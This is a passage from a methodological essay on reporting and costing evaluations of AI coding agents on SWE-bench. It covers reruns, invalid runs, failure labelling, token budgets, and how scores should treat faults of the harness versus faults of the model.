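- the number of planned and scored runs, and how the others ended, separately for each model;
- the rule for invalid runs, when the evaluators fixed it, how many reruns each model received, and the score before and after them;
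- the number of repeated runs, the standard error, and the range for any missing results;
- who or what labelled the failures, how many they read, and how often they agreed;
- the patches, test logs and trajectories, so that others can check the labels.

For the example, the main sentence could be "The agent resolved 380 of 500 tasks on the first run and 398 (79.6%) after one rerun of 30 tasks that had infrastructure errors."

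*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) shows that such disclosure is practical. For each agent set-up, it gives the number of reruns, exclusions and runs without a clear result among 882 runs. It also recalculates the results under two alternative rules, which make almost no difference.

Trajectories and lists of hidden requirements contain parts of the answers, so publishing everything could put those answers in the training data of later models. Benchmark developers could limit this risk by showing the sensitive files only to independent auditors, but other readers would then have to trust the auditors.

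### The cost, and the case for judging the whole system

Testing gold patches, testing do-nothing patches and regrading require no calls to a model, and recording how runs ended takes little extra work. Repeated runs and crossed comparisons are expensive. Testing four models in four harnesses, with five runs on each of the 500 Verified tasks, would take 40,000 runs. Buchanan and colleagues tried longer time limits on only some of their agents because of the cost.

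Failed runs can also use the most tokens. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 in Pi CLI on SWE-bench, 5% of the runs used about 83% of the tokens. A token limit would reduce the tokens needed for repeat runs, but it becomes part of the test and needs to be the same for every model.

Evaluators can save money by testing a new harness on a random subset of tasks. Testing it only on the tasks that the old harness failed can make it look better than it is, because some of those tasks would have passed on a second attempt anyway. Shi and Assunção found that giving every issue one model failed to solve to a second model raised the share of solved issues by 6.9 percentage points, and they attribute the gain to the extra attempt. A fair test would therefore also give the old harness another attempt at the same tasks.

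One objection to this work is that users care only about the whole system. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often affects performance on long tasks more than the choice between similarly capable models. For someone buying a coding tool, a harness that loses correct patches is a defect that the score should reflect.

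But a score for the whole system still has to leave out faults that belong to the evaluator:

| Cause of failure | Score for the whole system | Score for the model |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's machine crashed | Rerun | Rerun |
| A test rejected a correct patch | Repair the test and regrade | Repair the test and regrade |
| The harness lost a correct patch | Count as a failure | Try the model in another harness |
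| The model fails in every sound set-up | Count as a failure | Count as a failure |

The objection therefore removes the need to separate the model from the harness, which is the part of the procedure that takes the most resources, but the other checks remain necessary. Developers still need to separate the two to know what to repair.

A score for the whole system also applies only to that system, and users change it whenever they write a prompt or set a time limit. In the main experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, the information in the prompt affected results more than the size of the model or the time allowed. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. A buyer who gives the agent shorter instructions than the evaluator did may therefore get quite different results.
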